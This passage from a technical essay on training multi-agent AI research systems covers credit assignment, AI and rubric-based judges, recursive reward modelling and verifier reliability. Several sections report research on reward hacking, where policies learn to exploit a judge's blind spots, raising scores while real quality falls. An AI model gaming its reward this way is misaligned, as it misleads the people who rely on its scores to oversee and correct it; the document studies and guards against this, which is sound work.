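A simpler experiment removes a component's message and reruns what follows, which amounts to a difference reward with silence as the default. It needs no alternative messages, but Chen and colleagues show that it measures the value of having the searcher at all, not whether the searcher's notes were better than others it could have written. A writer that finds a gap in its notes may behave in ways it never would in a normal run.

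The resulting error is the same for every message the component could have written at that point, so it doesn't affect how those messages rank, but it distorts comparisons between components. In a three-agent team with rewards of 0 or 1, the average size of the error was 0.20 at the decision points where the choice of message mattered most. The error was positive at some points and negative at others, so it almost cancelled out overall, and some of it was probably sampling noise.

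Like other difference rewards, removal also gives no credit to two searchers that cover the same topic. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by averaging a component's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled:

$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{m\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here *N* is the whole team, *v*(*S*) is the reward that the group *S* would earn, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before component *m*. If five searchers cover topics 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, each of the two searchers on topic 1 comes before the other in half of the orders and gets 0.5. The other three get 1 each, and the five amounts add up to the total reward of 4. But an exact calculation needs a score for every group, and there are 32 groups for five searchers,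 256 for eight components and about 9 quadrillion for 53.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a training method that approximates each worker's Shapley value by removing that worker once from the full team. Two duplicate searchers would therefore get no credit. SHARP adds this credit to the shared reward and a score for valid tool calls, and gives the planner a scaled average of its workers' positive credits. Sending a second searcher to confirm a figure could lower that average, because a searcher that only confirms another's finding gets no credit.

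SHARP averaged 32.6 on four search benchmarks, 1.75 points above the best earlier method. After training, 13% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. In the other 83% or so, removing the worker didn't change whether the final answer was correct. So when the reward is only right or wrong, most single removals give no information about the worker.

### Credit from ordinary runs

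*COSAC* avoids extra scoring by fitting a formula to the rewards of ordinary runs. Its basic version treats the reward as a sum with one term per component:

$$f(a_1, \dots, a_K) = \varphi_1(a_1) + \dots + \varphi_K(a_K)$$

The developer sorts each component's outputs into kinds, such as broad and narrow plans, and uses a regression to estimate how much each kind adds to the reward. To include a component's influence on later ones, the developer has the policies generate new continuations and predicts their rewards with the regression formula. This requires running the components again, but not the judge. In the simulated teams, a shared reward worked slightly better for two agents, but larger teams learned faster with additive credit.

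A sum of separate terms can't represent the error in the bus report. Suppose two searchers each report boardings half the time and journeys the other half, and the report scores 2 if the units match and 1 if they don't. Whichever unit one searcher uses, the average score is 1.5, so the formula gives neither choice any credit. *COSAC* handles such cases by adding terms for pairs of outputs. In a game with the same structure, the formula explained 64% of the variation in new rewards with these terms and 18% without them. In a four-agent programming team, credit from a formula with pair terms cut the average shortfall in reward during training by 61% compared with a shared score. But one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of that improvement, and the two methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 runs.

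Pair terms need much more data than single terms. With ten kinds of output from each of eight components, there are 80 single terms and 2,800 pair terms. The bus error also depended on the checker, so modeling it would require terms for three components at once. Including every such combination would add another 56,000 terms.

### One baseline for each component

Even with a shared reward, the developer can correct for how often each component acts. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, keep the same team reward for every agent but normalise it separately, using the mean and standard deviation over the steps where that agent was active. With a common baseline, the squared size of an agent's updates grows by roughly

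$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where μ and σ describe the rewards of all runs, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ describe the rewards over agent *k*'s own steps.

Suppose nine of ten runs on a question succeed, so μ is 0.9 and σ is 0.3. A follow-up searcher acts three times in the failed run and once in a successful one. The common baseline gives −3 to each action in the failed run and +0.33 to the one in the successful run, so training strongly discourages most of what the searcher did, even if the planner called it only because the run was already going badly. Using the searcher's own mean of 0.25 and standard deviation of 0.43 changes these values to −0.58 and +1.73. The formula gives 6.8 for the common baseline and 1 for the separate one.

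In one experiment, a search team whose agents had separate 7-billion-parameter models stopped calling its search agent when trained with a common baseline. It answered 28.0% of questions correctly, compared with 43.8% after training with separate normalisation. In the other three search set-ups, separate normalisation raised accuracy by only about 1 to 2.4 points. The method prevents this failure, but it doesn't identify which components contributed. If all eight components act once in every run, they still receive the same number.

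### Scores and labels from an AI judge

An AI judge can score each action without any reruns. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) trains teams this way, with a language model as a coach. The paper identifies reward hacking as a key difficulty, since the coach's scores may rise while the team's success stalls or falls. To help detect this, it recommends tracking simple measures of behaviour during training, such as response length and the rate of tool calls.

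A trained scorer can also guide a team of agents while it works. *MASPRM* (2025) scores unfinished transcripts so that a search procedure can drop poor branches early. On school mathematics problems, one call to the scorer took 0.16 seconds, and one call to an agent took 18.94 seconds. So far, the method covers only tasks with checkable answers and teams with fixed roles, so it does not yet cover open-ended research reports.

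A more cautious approach uses a judge only to decide which components should share in the team's success or failure. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method from the Chinese company Ant Group. The method gives a judge the question, the correct answer, and a sub-agent's assignment, report and supporting evidence. The judge labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful according to its research value, whether or not the main agent used it. Helpful reports can receive only positive credit from the team's result, and harmful ones only negative credit. Neutral reports, including any on which the judge's confidence is below 0.8, receive the team's credit unchanged.

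In a failed run with an advantage of −1.2, a searcher with sound notes would receive 0, and one that made a misleading claim would still receive −1.2. The method then scales these numbers for team size. The judge's label never adds a reward of its own, so a sub-agent can't earn credit from a favorable label in a failed run.

The test used BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The team of agents answered 72.5% correctly before reinforcement learning. Training with shared credit lowered this to 71.0%, and training only the main agent, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, lowered it to 70.4%. Routing credit by the labels raised it to 73.5%, 2.5 points above shared credit but only 1 point above the starting model. It also shortened the longest chain of steps in a run by 24.5% compared with shared credit. The share of reports labeled helpful also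 rose, but this is weaker evidence because the same kind of judge produced those labels and guided the training.

### Choosing a method

The table compares what each method adds to the cost of ordinary runs.

| Method | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate normalisation | Almost none | Can't tell apart components that act equally often in every run |
| Additive decomposition | A regression and unscored continuations | Misses combinations without extra terms |
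| AI scores for actions | A judge call per action | Scores can rise without better results |
| Credit routed by report labels | A judge call per report | Needs correct answers during training |
| Removing a component | A partial rerun per component | Gives duplicates no credit |
| Exact Shapley values | A score for every possible group | Cost doubles with each component |
| C3 | Several partial reruns per alternative | Needs complete records and many scores |
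| Optimas | Partial reruns for pairs and full runs for tests | Can miss joint changes |

The owner of the research system should start with the shared reward and normalise it separately for each component, which takes almost no extra compute. If one component still doesn't improve, the owner should try C3 on a few dozen of its decision points and compare the rankings from two halves of the rollouts. If the rankings disagree, the owner needs more rollouts, or the component's choices may matter too little to be worth measuring. If they agree, the owner can use the same rollouts to test signals that take less compute, such as an AI judge's scores.

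C3 works well for training when the judge is cheap and the owner can restore a run exactly, for example with a saved copy of the web. It suits the writer and the searchers better than the planner, because fewer components have to run again after them. Optimas is more useful if the owner can change only prompts, settings or the choice of model for some components. If people have to judge the reports, additive decomposition makes better use of each score. The owner can add pair terms for components suspected of affecting the score in combination, such as two searchers' choices of units.

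Assigning credit by report labels works best on practice questions with known answers. When the owner can't rerun anything, as with searches on live websites, the main option is to have an AI score individual actions. The owner should then check regularly that the judge's scores for complete reports rise along with the action scores.

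## Scoring work that is too large for one judge

The owner's setup so far depends on a judge being able to score a finished report. Suppose the city now wants a 40-page review of its transport policy, with 20 findings that each rest on several sources. If an expert needs an hour to check one finding, checking the whole review takes 20 hours, and training needs scores for thousands of reviews. An AI judge can read all 40 pages in one pass, but it has little room in that pass to open every source and compare every pair of figures. The owner therefore has to split the evaluation into parts small enough to check, then combine the results.

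### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on easier evaluation tasks help people with harder ones. People first train a model on work they can judge unaided. That model then helps them evaluate a second model's work on a harder task, for example by summarising the work or checking details. They use these assisted judgements to train the second model, which can then help them judge a third.

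One example is a model that writes a fantasy novel. Assistant models help the person judging it by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop. For the transport review, the owner could first train a model to check whether a source supports a figure, which an expert can judge in minutes. With that model's help, experts could judge whole findings and train a second model to do the same. The second model could then help them judge complete reviews.

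The method only works if evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding a route can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed one is quick. The assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, because checking it can be as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues expect the assumption to hold again if the model must also explain its answer.

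The breakdown also has to cover everything that matters. If the assistants check every figure against its source but none compares the figures with one another, training can make mismatched units more common without lowering the score. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose the breakdown and another could look for omissions. They leave open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

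The 2018 paper proposed a research direction but didn't test the recursive method. Developers have since built several of its parts, including judges that write critiques and models that evaluate other models' evaluations. *ReflectRM* (2026), for instance, presents a judge that can also compare two critiques of the same pair of answers. A longer chain, in which people use each model to help train the next, is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that errors would stay small from one model to the next. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, says that people would also need tools to detect deceptive behaviour in both the reward model and the model it trains.

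### How small errors add up

Suppose the review is sound only if all 20 findings are, and a judge is right about each finding 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 judgements are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A judge that passes a review only when it finds no fault in any of the 20 findings would reject 64% of sound reviews. To get all 20 right 95% of the time, it would need to be 99.7% accurate on each.

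Voting helps a great deal if the errors really are independent. With three votes on each finding, the majority is right with probability

$$0.95^3 + 3 \times 0.95^2 \times 0.05 = 0.993$$

and the chance of 20 correct majorities is 86%. But judges share some errors, as ensembles of reward models do. The last column of the table assumes that half of each judge's errors mislead every vote.

| Votes per finding | All 20 right, independent errors | All 20 right, half the errors shared |
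|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 58% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60% |

Judges of AI agents that operate computers show both kinds of error. According to *OSReward* (2026), rerunning a judge on the same input changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. Voting can average out this noise, but adding different judges did not improve accuracy. For 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict, yet a vote could not identify which judge to trust. More reasoning helped the weakest judges by a few points and the strongest hardly at all.

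A reward that averages the 20 judgements is less sensitive to the judge's mistakes. With 95% accuracy, the judge makes one mistake per review on average, which moves the score by only 5 points out of 100. But a review with one disastrous false finding can still score 95. The owner can combine the two approaches by averaging most findings and putting a gate on the few that the main conclusion depends on. If five findings need to pass the gate, a judge that votes once on each gets all five right 77% of the time.

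### Judges that reason before scoring

An ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A reasoning judge writes an evaluation before scoring and can reach a different score on each attempt, so developers can use more computation on a judgement by sampling several evaluations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. For each query, the judge writes down the principles that a good answer should meet, critiques the answers against them and scores each answer from 1 to 10. It repeats this with the answers in a different order, and each answer's final score is the sum of its scores.

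The researchers trained the judge in two stages. They first collected evaluations from existing models, discarding those that chose the wrong answer and dropping queries that every evaluation got right. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the judge scored the best answer highest and −1 if it didn't. They also trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether an evaluation was correct. Only the half of the evaluations it rated most likely to be correct counted towards the total.

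The table shows average results on four tests of picking the better answer.

| Evaluations per query | All counted | Only the more promising half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The first seven extra evaluations added 2.7 points and the next 24 added only 0.4, as one would expect if the evaluations share many of the remaining errors. Filtering the evaluations helped more than quadrupling their number did. The meta reward model is a small working example of the recursive idea, since one model judges another's judgements. But its labels came from existing preference data rather than from people it had helped to judge something harder.

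The reasoning judge DeepSeek-GRM did worse than an ordinary reward model of the same size on questions with checkable answers. The ordinary model scored 66.7, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 60.4 with 32 evaluations and 63.2 with filtering. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. On a sample from another benchmark, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did worse than a judge built on an older DeepSeek model.

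More recent work suggests that the benefit of reasoning depends on the question. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines quick scoring with written reasoning in one model. On JudgeBench, a test of judges, its 8-billion-parameter version scored 65.1 in fast mode, 72.4 in slow mode and 73.0 in hybrid mode. Slow judgement raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 58.6 to 77.6 but lowered it slightly on knowledge questions, from 62.6 to 61.9. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) also argues that researchers have concentrated on making judges' reasoning longer when they should fit its form to the task. A reasoning judge could work out that boardings and journeys aren't comparable if the review gives the units, but it needs the sources to find the true passenger count.

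Written evaluations also take time to generate. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) replaces them with a short sequence of internal vectors, which makes judging much faster at similar accuracy. People can't read those vectors, so a separate model reconstructs an assessment for each criterion afterwards. The owner would have to trust the reconstruction as well as the judge.

### Rubrics as rewards

DeepSeek-GRM's results also show that the criteria matter. When it skipped writing principles, its score with a single evaluation fell from 69.9 to 67.5. In an earlier test, GPT-4o gained nothing from principles it had written itself, but improved when the researchers kept only those that had led to correct judgements. A rubric fixes the criteria in advance, so people can inspect and correct them before training.

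Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion was labelled as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). In one version, a judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 16 answers per question.

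The version with one overall score worked best. In relative terms, it beat training on a judge's direct score without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. In a further HealthBench experiment, models trained with physician-written rubrics scored 34.8%. Models trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubrics were based on reference answers and 32.0% when they were not.

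The 31% gain is probably too favourable, because GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation. Some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence, because a wrong multiple-choice answer is much harder to pass off as correct.

A rubric score is a weighted sum, so it can hide a serious fault. Suppose a rubric for the bus finding has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is that the two figures measure the same thing. A report that fails only this criterion scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 66%. A report with comparable figures that omits a source (0.7) and a minor detail (0.3) gets the same score. The owner should therefore treat the essential criterion as a gate.

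Rubrics are also used for longer work and at larger companies. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning to write rubrics for research reports. Using these rubrics as rewards for a research agent led to better reports than using general rubrics written by people or rubrics written by GPT-5. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although the companies often document them only partly.

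### How training exploits a rubric

A policy can raise its rubric score by misleading the judge or by exploiting what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

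Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end most of the new credit the policy was learning to get was wrong. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

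The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The bus finding could produce all three.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the unit and the source, and the report gives only the source |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The report never gives the unit, but the judge infers it |
| Accepting something related | 29.4% | The report discusses passenger counts in general, but not these two |

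The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but with nearly the same proportions of each type. That suggests the two judges have similar weaknesses, so a vote between them may remove fewer errors than their separate accuracies imply. Splitting the criterion "gives the unit and the source" in two would directly address the largest group of mistakes.

A better judge didn't solve the other problem. On medical questions, the reference judges using the rubrics preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

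The rubrics probably explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should mention but very hard to list every way it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This explanation rests on correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once per setting. Still, all three reference judges agreed on the direction of the changes. AI judges often favour longer answers, so their preference for the original model, which wrote shorter ones, is more convincing.

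The study also offers a warning sign that takes fairly little compute to measure. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely followed the reference judges' scores during training and peaked within 100 steps of their peak, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

### Making rubrics harder to exploit

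A policy can learn a trick for a particular criterion because that criterion earns the same reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each step and scores all the answers to a question on the remaining criteria. If a rubric has three near-copies of one criterion and each is dropped independently with a probability of 50%, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. A variant groups similar criteria and drops them as a block, which removes all three half of the time.

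When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, its score from a stronger judge on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. Dropout, which removed about half of the criteria, raised the average score from the stronger judge between steps 400 and 600 by 2.0 points on medical questions and 7.0 points on science questions. The peak score rose less, to 31.5% on medical questions and by 2.3 points on science questions. Even with dropout, the science score later fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropout therefore mainly limits the damage from training too long, and the owner still needs to know when to stop.

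It also helps to know which of a judge's flaws a policy is likely to find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a test environment in which researchers plant known biases in a judge and observe how training exploits them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies judges that compare mathematics answers with a reference answer. It multiplies how often the starting policy produces each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts one trick 90% of the time but the policy tries it once in 1,000 answers, the product is 0.0009. If the judge accepts another trick 30% of the time and the policy tries it once in 50 answers, the product is 0.006, so training should exploit the second trick first.

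The product correctly identified the first trick in all 12 of the main training runs where exploitation occurred, whereas the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where successes are rare and so group normalisation magnifies a false success. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had taught it the tricks because it almost never produced them on its own. For the research system, the result is a reason to sample the starting policy's reviews before training and look for low-effort habits that the judge accepts, especially on the hardest questions.

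### Scoring each step

A rubric for the finished review can miss faults in how the system produced it. Process scoring gives each step its own score. The developer labels steps as right or wrong, trains a scorer on those labels, and combines the step scores into one score for the whole run. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. *DeCoRL* (Gao, Liang and colleagues) cites 2023 work by Lightman and colleagues that used feedback on individual steps to reach 78% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

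Labelling steps by hand takes a lot of expert time. Gao and colleagues also cite Math-Shepherd, which creates labels without people, and OmegaPRM, which used a search procedure to create 1.5 million labels. Automatic labelling usually counts how many rollouts from a given step reach the right answer. This requires known answers, and it measures whether the run can recover rather than whether the step was correct. If the checker catches 90% of misread tables, misreading a table will look nearly harmless.

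Combining the scores is difficult in long runs. Multiplying them treats each score as the probability that a step is correct, but a run of 4,000 steps, each 99.9% likely to be correct, scores only about 2%. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but one mistaken judgement can give a good run a low score. An average is more stable but easy to exploit. A run with one wrong step in ten scores 0.90, and the policy can raise this to 0.99 by adding 90 trivial steps.

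Process scores work better with a score for the result than without one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematical solutions, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss. It also cites an experiment in which combining checkable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone. In the research system, step scores would suit narrow actions such as copying a figure from a table, but they would miss the error in the bus report if each searcher copied its own figure correctly.

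### Dividing the judgement among specialists

Several specialised scorers can each examine one aspect of the work. DeCoRL, which Gao and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, divides a task among nine modules. Some check facts, style, calculations and logical consistency, and one combines the results. The modules receive the same input and work in parallel. They return their results in a standard format, and a fixed procedure merges them.

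Each module's reward combines a score for its own output with its difference reward, which uses silence as the default. Training updates one module at a time while the others stay fixed, then adjusts them all together. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can detect subtle errors despite differences in style, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 80.8%. It scored 76.1% without the difference reward and 74.3% without the standard format. Working in parallel also cut the time for a ten-step problem from 1,202 to 316 milliseconds.

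Gao and colleagues report a lead of 10.7 points over the best earlier model on RM-Bench, but that model has only 8 billion parameters. Their 7-billion-parameter version leads that model by 1.5 points, so much of the 10.7-point lead may come from size. They also state that the modules' contributions can't add up to more than the total score, but this isn't always true. If two modules are both essential, removing either loses the whole score, so their contributions add up to twice the total.

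The main weakness is that one reward model scores all nine modules. If it tends to accept implied units, the fact-checking and consistency modules will both learn to accept them, and their apparent agreement will be a shared error. As with ensembles, using several reward models trained on different comparisons and shown different evidence would reduce this risk. For example, one could see the sources and another the calculations.

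Specialists can also miss faults that appear only when findings from different areas are compared. Checking every pair of the review's 20 findings would take 190 judgements. It takes less work to have the searchers enter every figure in a table with its unit, period and source, and have one scorer read the whole table for mismatches. The scorer depends on the table being accurate, so someone should compare a sample of its rows with the sources.

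### The computing cost of scoring

An ordinary reward model scores an answer in a single pass, but testing an output by running it can take far more computation. In *DistRS*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and the Chinese company ByteDance measured the scoring load for a model learning to write code for graphics processors (GPUs). Scoring one program means compiling it, which usually takes about 50 seconds on ordinary processors (CPUs), and then running it for a few seconds on a GPU that nothing else is using. Each round of training had 2,048 programs, so compiling them all would take about 28 hours on one machine. At ByteDance, scoring for tasks like this can occupy thousands of CPUs and hundreds of GPUs, and Zhu and colleagues say that in the heaviest cases it takes about as many resources as training itself.

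Scoring also took more computation as training went on. Early on, many programs failed to compile and never reached a GPU, but more of them ran as the model improved. Within a round, there were no programs to score about half the time, while at the busiest moments more than 180 arrived within ten seconds. A fixed number of machines would sit idle for part of the round and cause delays in the rest.

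Training can't continue until the last score in a batch arrives, so only the program that will finish last is urgent. DistRS can delay the others as long as they finish before it. It replays the previous batch in a simulation to find the smallest number of machines that would cause almost no delay. It keeps some spare capacity for programs that might run until the time limit, because nobody can identify these in advance. When several training jobs share the machines, the batch due to finish first has priority.

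DistRS cut GPU time for scoring by a factor of up to 3.79 and CPU time by a factor of up to 2.16 when six jobs ran at once. The average delay was under a second, in rounds of more than 600 seconds. The baseline gave each job its own machines and never let a program wait, so part of the saving came from sharing machines. All six jobs also replayed the same recorded workload. Zhu and colleagues didn't test AI judges, but a training batch also has to wait for its slowest AI judge.

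Better scheduling reduces idle time but not the number of judgements. With four versions of the transport review, 20 findings and three votes on each, the judge runs 240 times, while the eight components produce only 32 outputs. Testing every component with C3, which needed 128 scores for the original report, would take 7,680 judge calls. The owner can reduce the 240 calls to 12 by having the judge mark all 20 findings in one call, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their rubrics. But one misreading can then affect the marks for several findings, so errors in those marks are less independent.

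The owner can save more by checking some findings more thoroughly than others. An inexpensive judge can score every review with one call each, and the owner can request extra votes or written reasoning for the findings that the main conclusion depends on. A stronger judge can then score a sample. Yang and colleagues used one that cost 20 times as much as their training judge, so applying it to one review in 20 would double the cost of scoring.

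## Testing the reward signal and keeping it valid

A transport review can score highly because it is good or because the judge is wrong, and the owner can't tell which from the score alone. To check the judge, the owner can test it before training on outputs whose correct verdicts they already know. During training, they can compare its verdicts with a stronger judge's, then read the highest-scoring outputs. They repeat the tests whenever any component changes.

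### Outputs with known verdicts

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier this way at Meta. Gaia2 is a set of 1,120 tasks for AI agents on a simulated smartphone with email, calendar, taxi and other apps. For each task, people wrote the shortest list of actions that completes it, counting only actions that change something, such as sending an email. The verifier checks the agent's run for each of these actions. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. A language model judges whether free text, such as the reply itself, is equivalent to the text in the human-written list. The verifier also checks the order of the actions and, where it matters, their timing.

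To test the verifier, the team changed the reference actions, knowing which changes would keep them correct and which would make them wrong, and compared the verifier's verdicts with the expected ones. The owner of the research system could do the same with a sound bus report. Rewording a paragraph or swapping the order of two findings should leave the verdict unchanged, while replacing a count of journeys with a count of boardings should make the judge reject the report. A program can make many of these changes, so the owner can rerun the whole set each time someone edits the judge's prompt.

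Froger and colleagues point out that such tests catch only the mistakes someone anticipated, and that altered runs may not resemble real ones. So they also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared their verifier with a language model that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt.

| Scorer | Agreement with the hand labels | Accepted runs that were correct | Correct runs that it accepted |
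|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

Both scorers used the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the difference comes from how they used it. The verifier uses a program for exact comparisons and the model only for narrow questions about text. In the research system, a program could compare the units and dates of two figures, leaving the judge to decide whether the conclusion follows from them.

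### When successes are rare

The verifier's 99% applies only to runs like the 450 in the test. Judging by the published rates, about a third of those were successful. The same verifier can do much worse when successes are rare. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of successful attempts and 2% of failed ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 attempts.

| Attempts that succeed | Successful attempts accepted | Failed attempts accepted | Share of rewards that are undeserved |
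|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 47.5 | 199 | 81% |

In general, if *s* is the success rate, *t* the share of successes that the verifier accepts and *f* the share of failures that it accepts, then

$$\text{undeserved share} = \frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f + st}$$

Adding components can push a system towards the bottom row. If a report is sound only when every component does its job, and each independently does so 90% of the time, eight components all succeed 43% of the time and 53 components only 0.4% of the time.

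Even Gaia2's verifier would be unreliable when successful attempts are rare. Its published rates imply that it wrongly accepted one or two of about 300 failed runs, or roughly 0.5%. At that rate, if only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, about half of the runs it accepted would be failures.

It takes a lot of testing to show that a verifier is accurate enough to use when successes are rare. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, the verifier can accept at most about 0.05% of failures to keep undeserved rewards below 10%. If a verifier rejects all *n* faulty outputs in a test, its true error rate on such outputs is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), so the owner would need to test it on about 5,700 faulty outputs without it accepting any. Starting with easier questions is usually simpler. If the system succeeds on 20% of attempts, the verifier with a 2% error rate gives only 8% of its rewards to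 failures.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Training can succeed even when many rewards are wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, each with three tests. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result in randomly chosen groups of attempts, counting passes as failures and failures as passes. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the model's average score on new problems stayed within 1 percentage point of its score after training with correct results. With 30% inverted, the score fell by about 2 points, and with 40% it fell by much more.

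A short calculation explains this tolerance. Inverting a group's results reverses the sign of its advantages, the numbers that tell training which attempts to encourage. If *A* is the correct advantage and *p* the chance of inversion, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

With *p* at 20%, the training signal still points in the right direction on average, at 60% of its correct strength. Errors in single attempts seem to do more harm, because they change how attempts rank within a group. The best score was 0.864 out of 1 with 10% of single attempts inverted, 0.891 with 10% of whole groups inverted, and 0.900 with correct results. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

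The paper's title overstates the evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of inverting 20% of groups runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Successes were also common, since the model scored 0.487 before any training. Most importantly, the errors were random each time the model encountered a problem, so it couldn't learn to cause them. Plesner and colleagues say they didn't model persistent blind spots.

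They came closer to that case when they replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted the results. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.704 for a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one was less often right when it accepted a result. As training continued, the smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the model's score on the real tests fell to 0.652. Each judge was used in only one training run, so the exact figures could shift, but the decline looks like over-optimisation.

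The owner therefore needs to know which mistakes the judge makes as well as how many. A judge that accepts 2% of faulty bus reports might accept 2% of each of twenty equally common kinds of fault, or 40% of one kind and none of the others. In the second case, the writer can learn to produce that fault. Sorting the results by type of alteration distinguishes these cases, provided there are enough examples of each type.

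### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Public benchmarks test whether a reward model correctly ranks outputs that have already been judged. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several equally good answers. On most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

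A reward model's score on the benchmark predicts well how it will perform in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other tests. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.87.

The benchmark is a much weaker guide to reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the language model Tulu 3 8B. The benchmark identified the poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different version of the language model from the one being trained. Results also dropped when a reward model had learned from different prompts. They conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient, and advise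 developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found an even worse mismatch. Among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results from training against them.

The dependence on the policy is a problem for a compound system because, if the planner, searchers, writer and checker come from different base models, no single reward model can share its origins with all of them. None of these studies tested that case or scored the joint work of several components. The owner can use a benchmark to rule out weak reward models, then run a short training trial with each remaining one and have people compare the resulting reports.

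### A stronger judge during training

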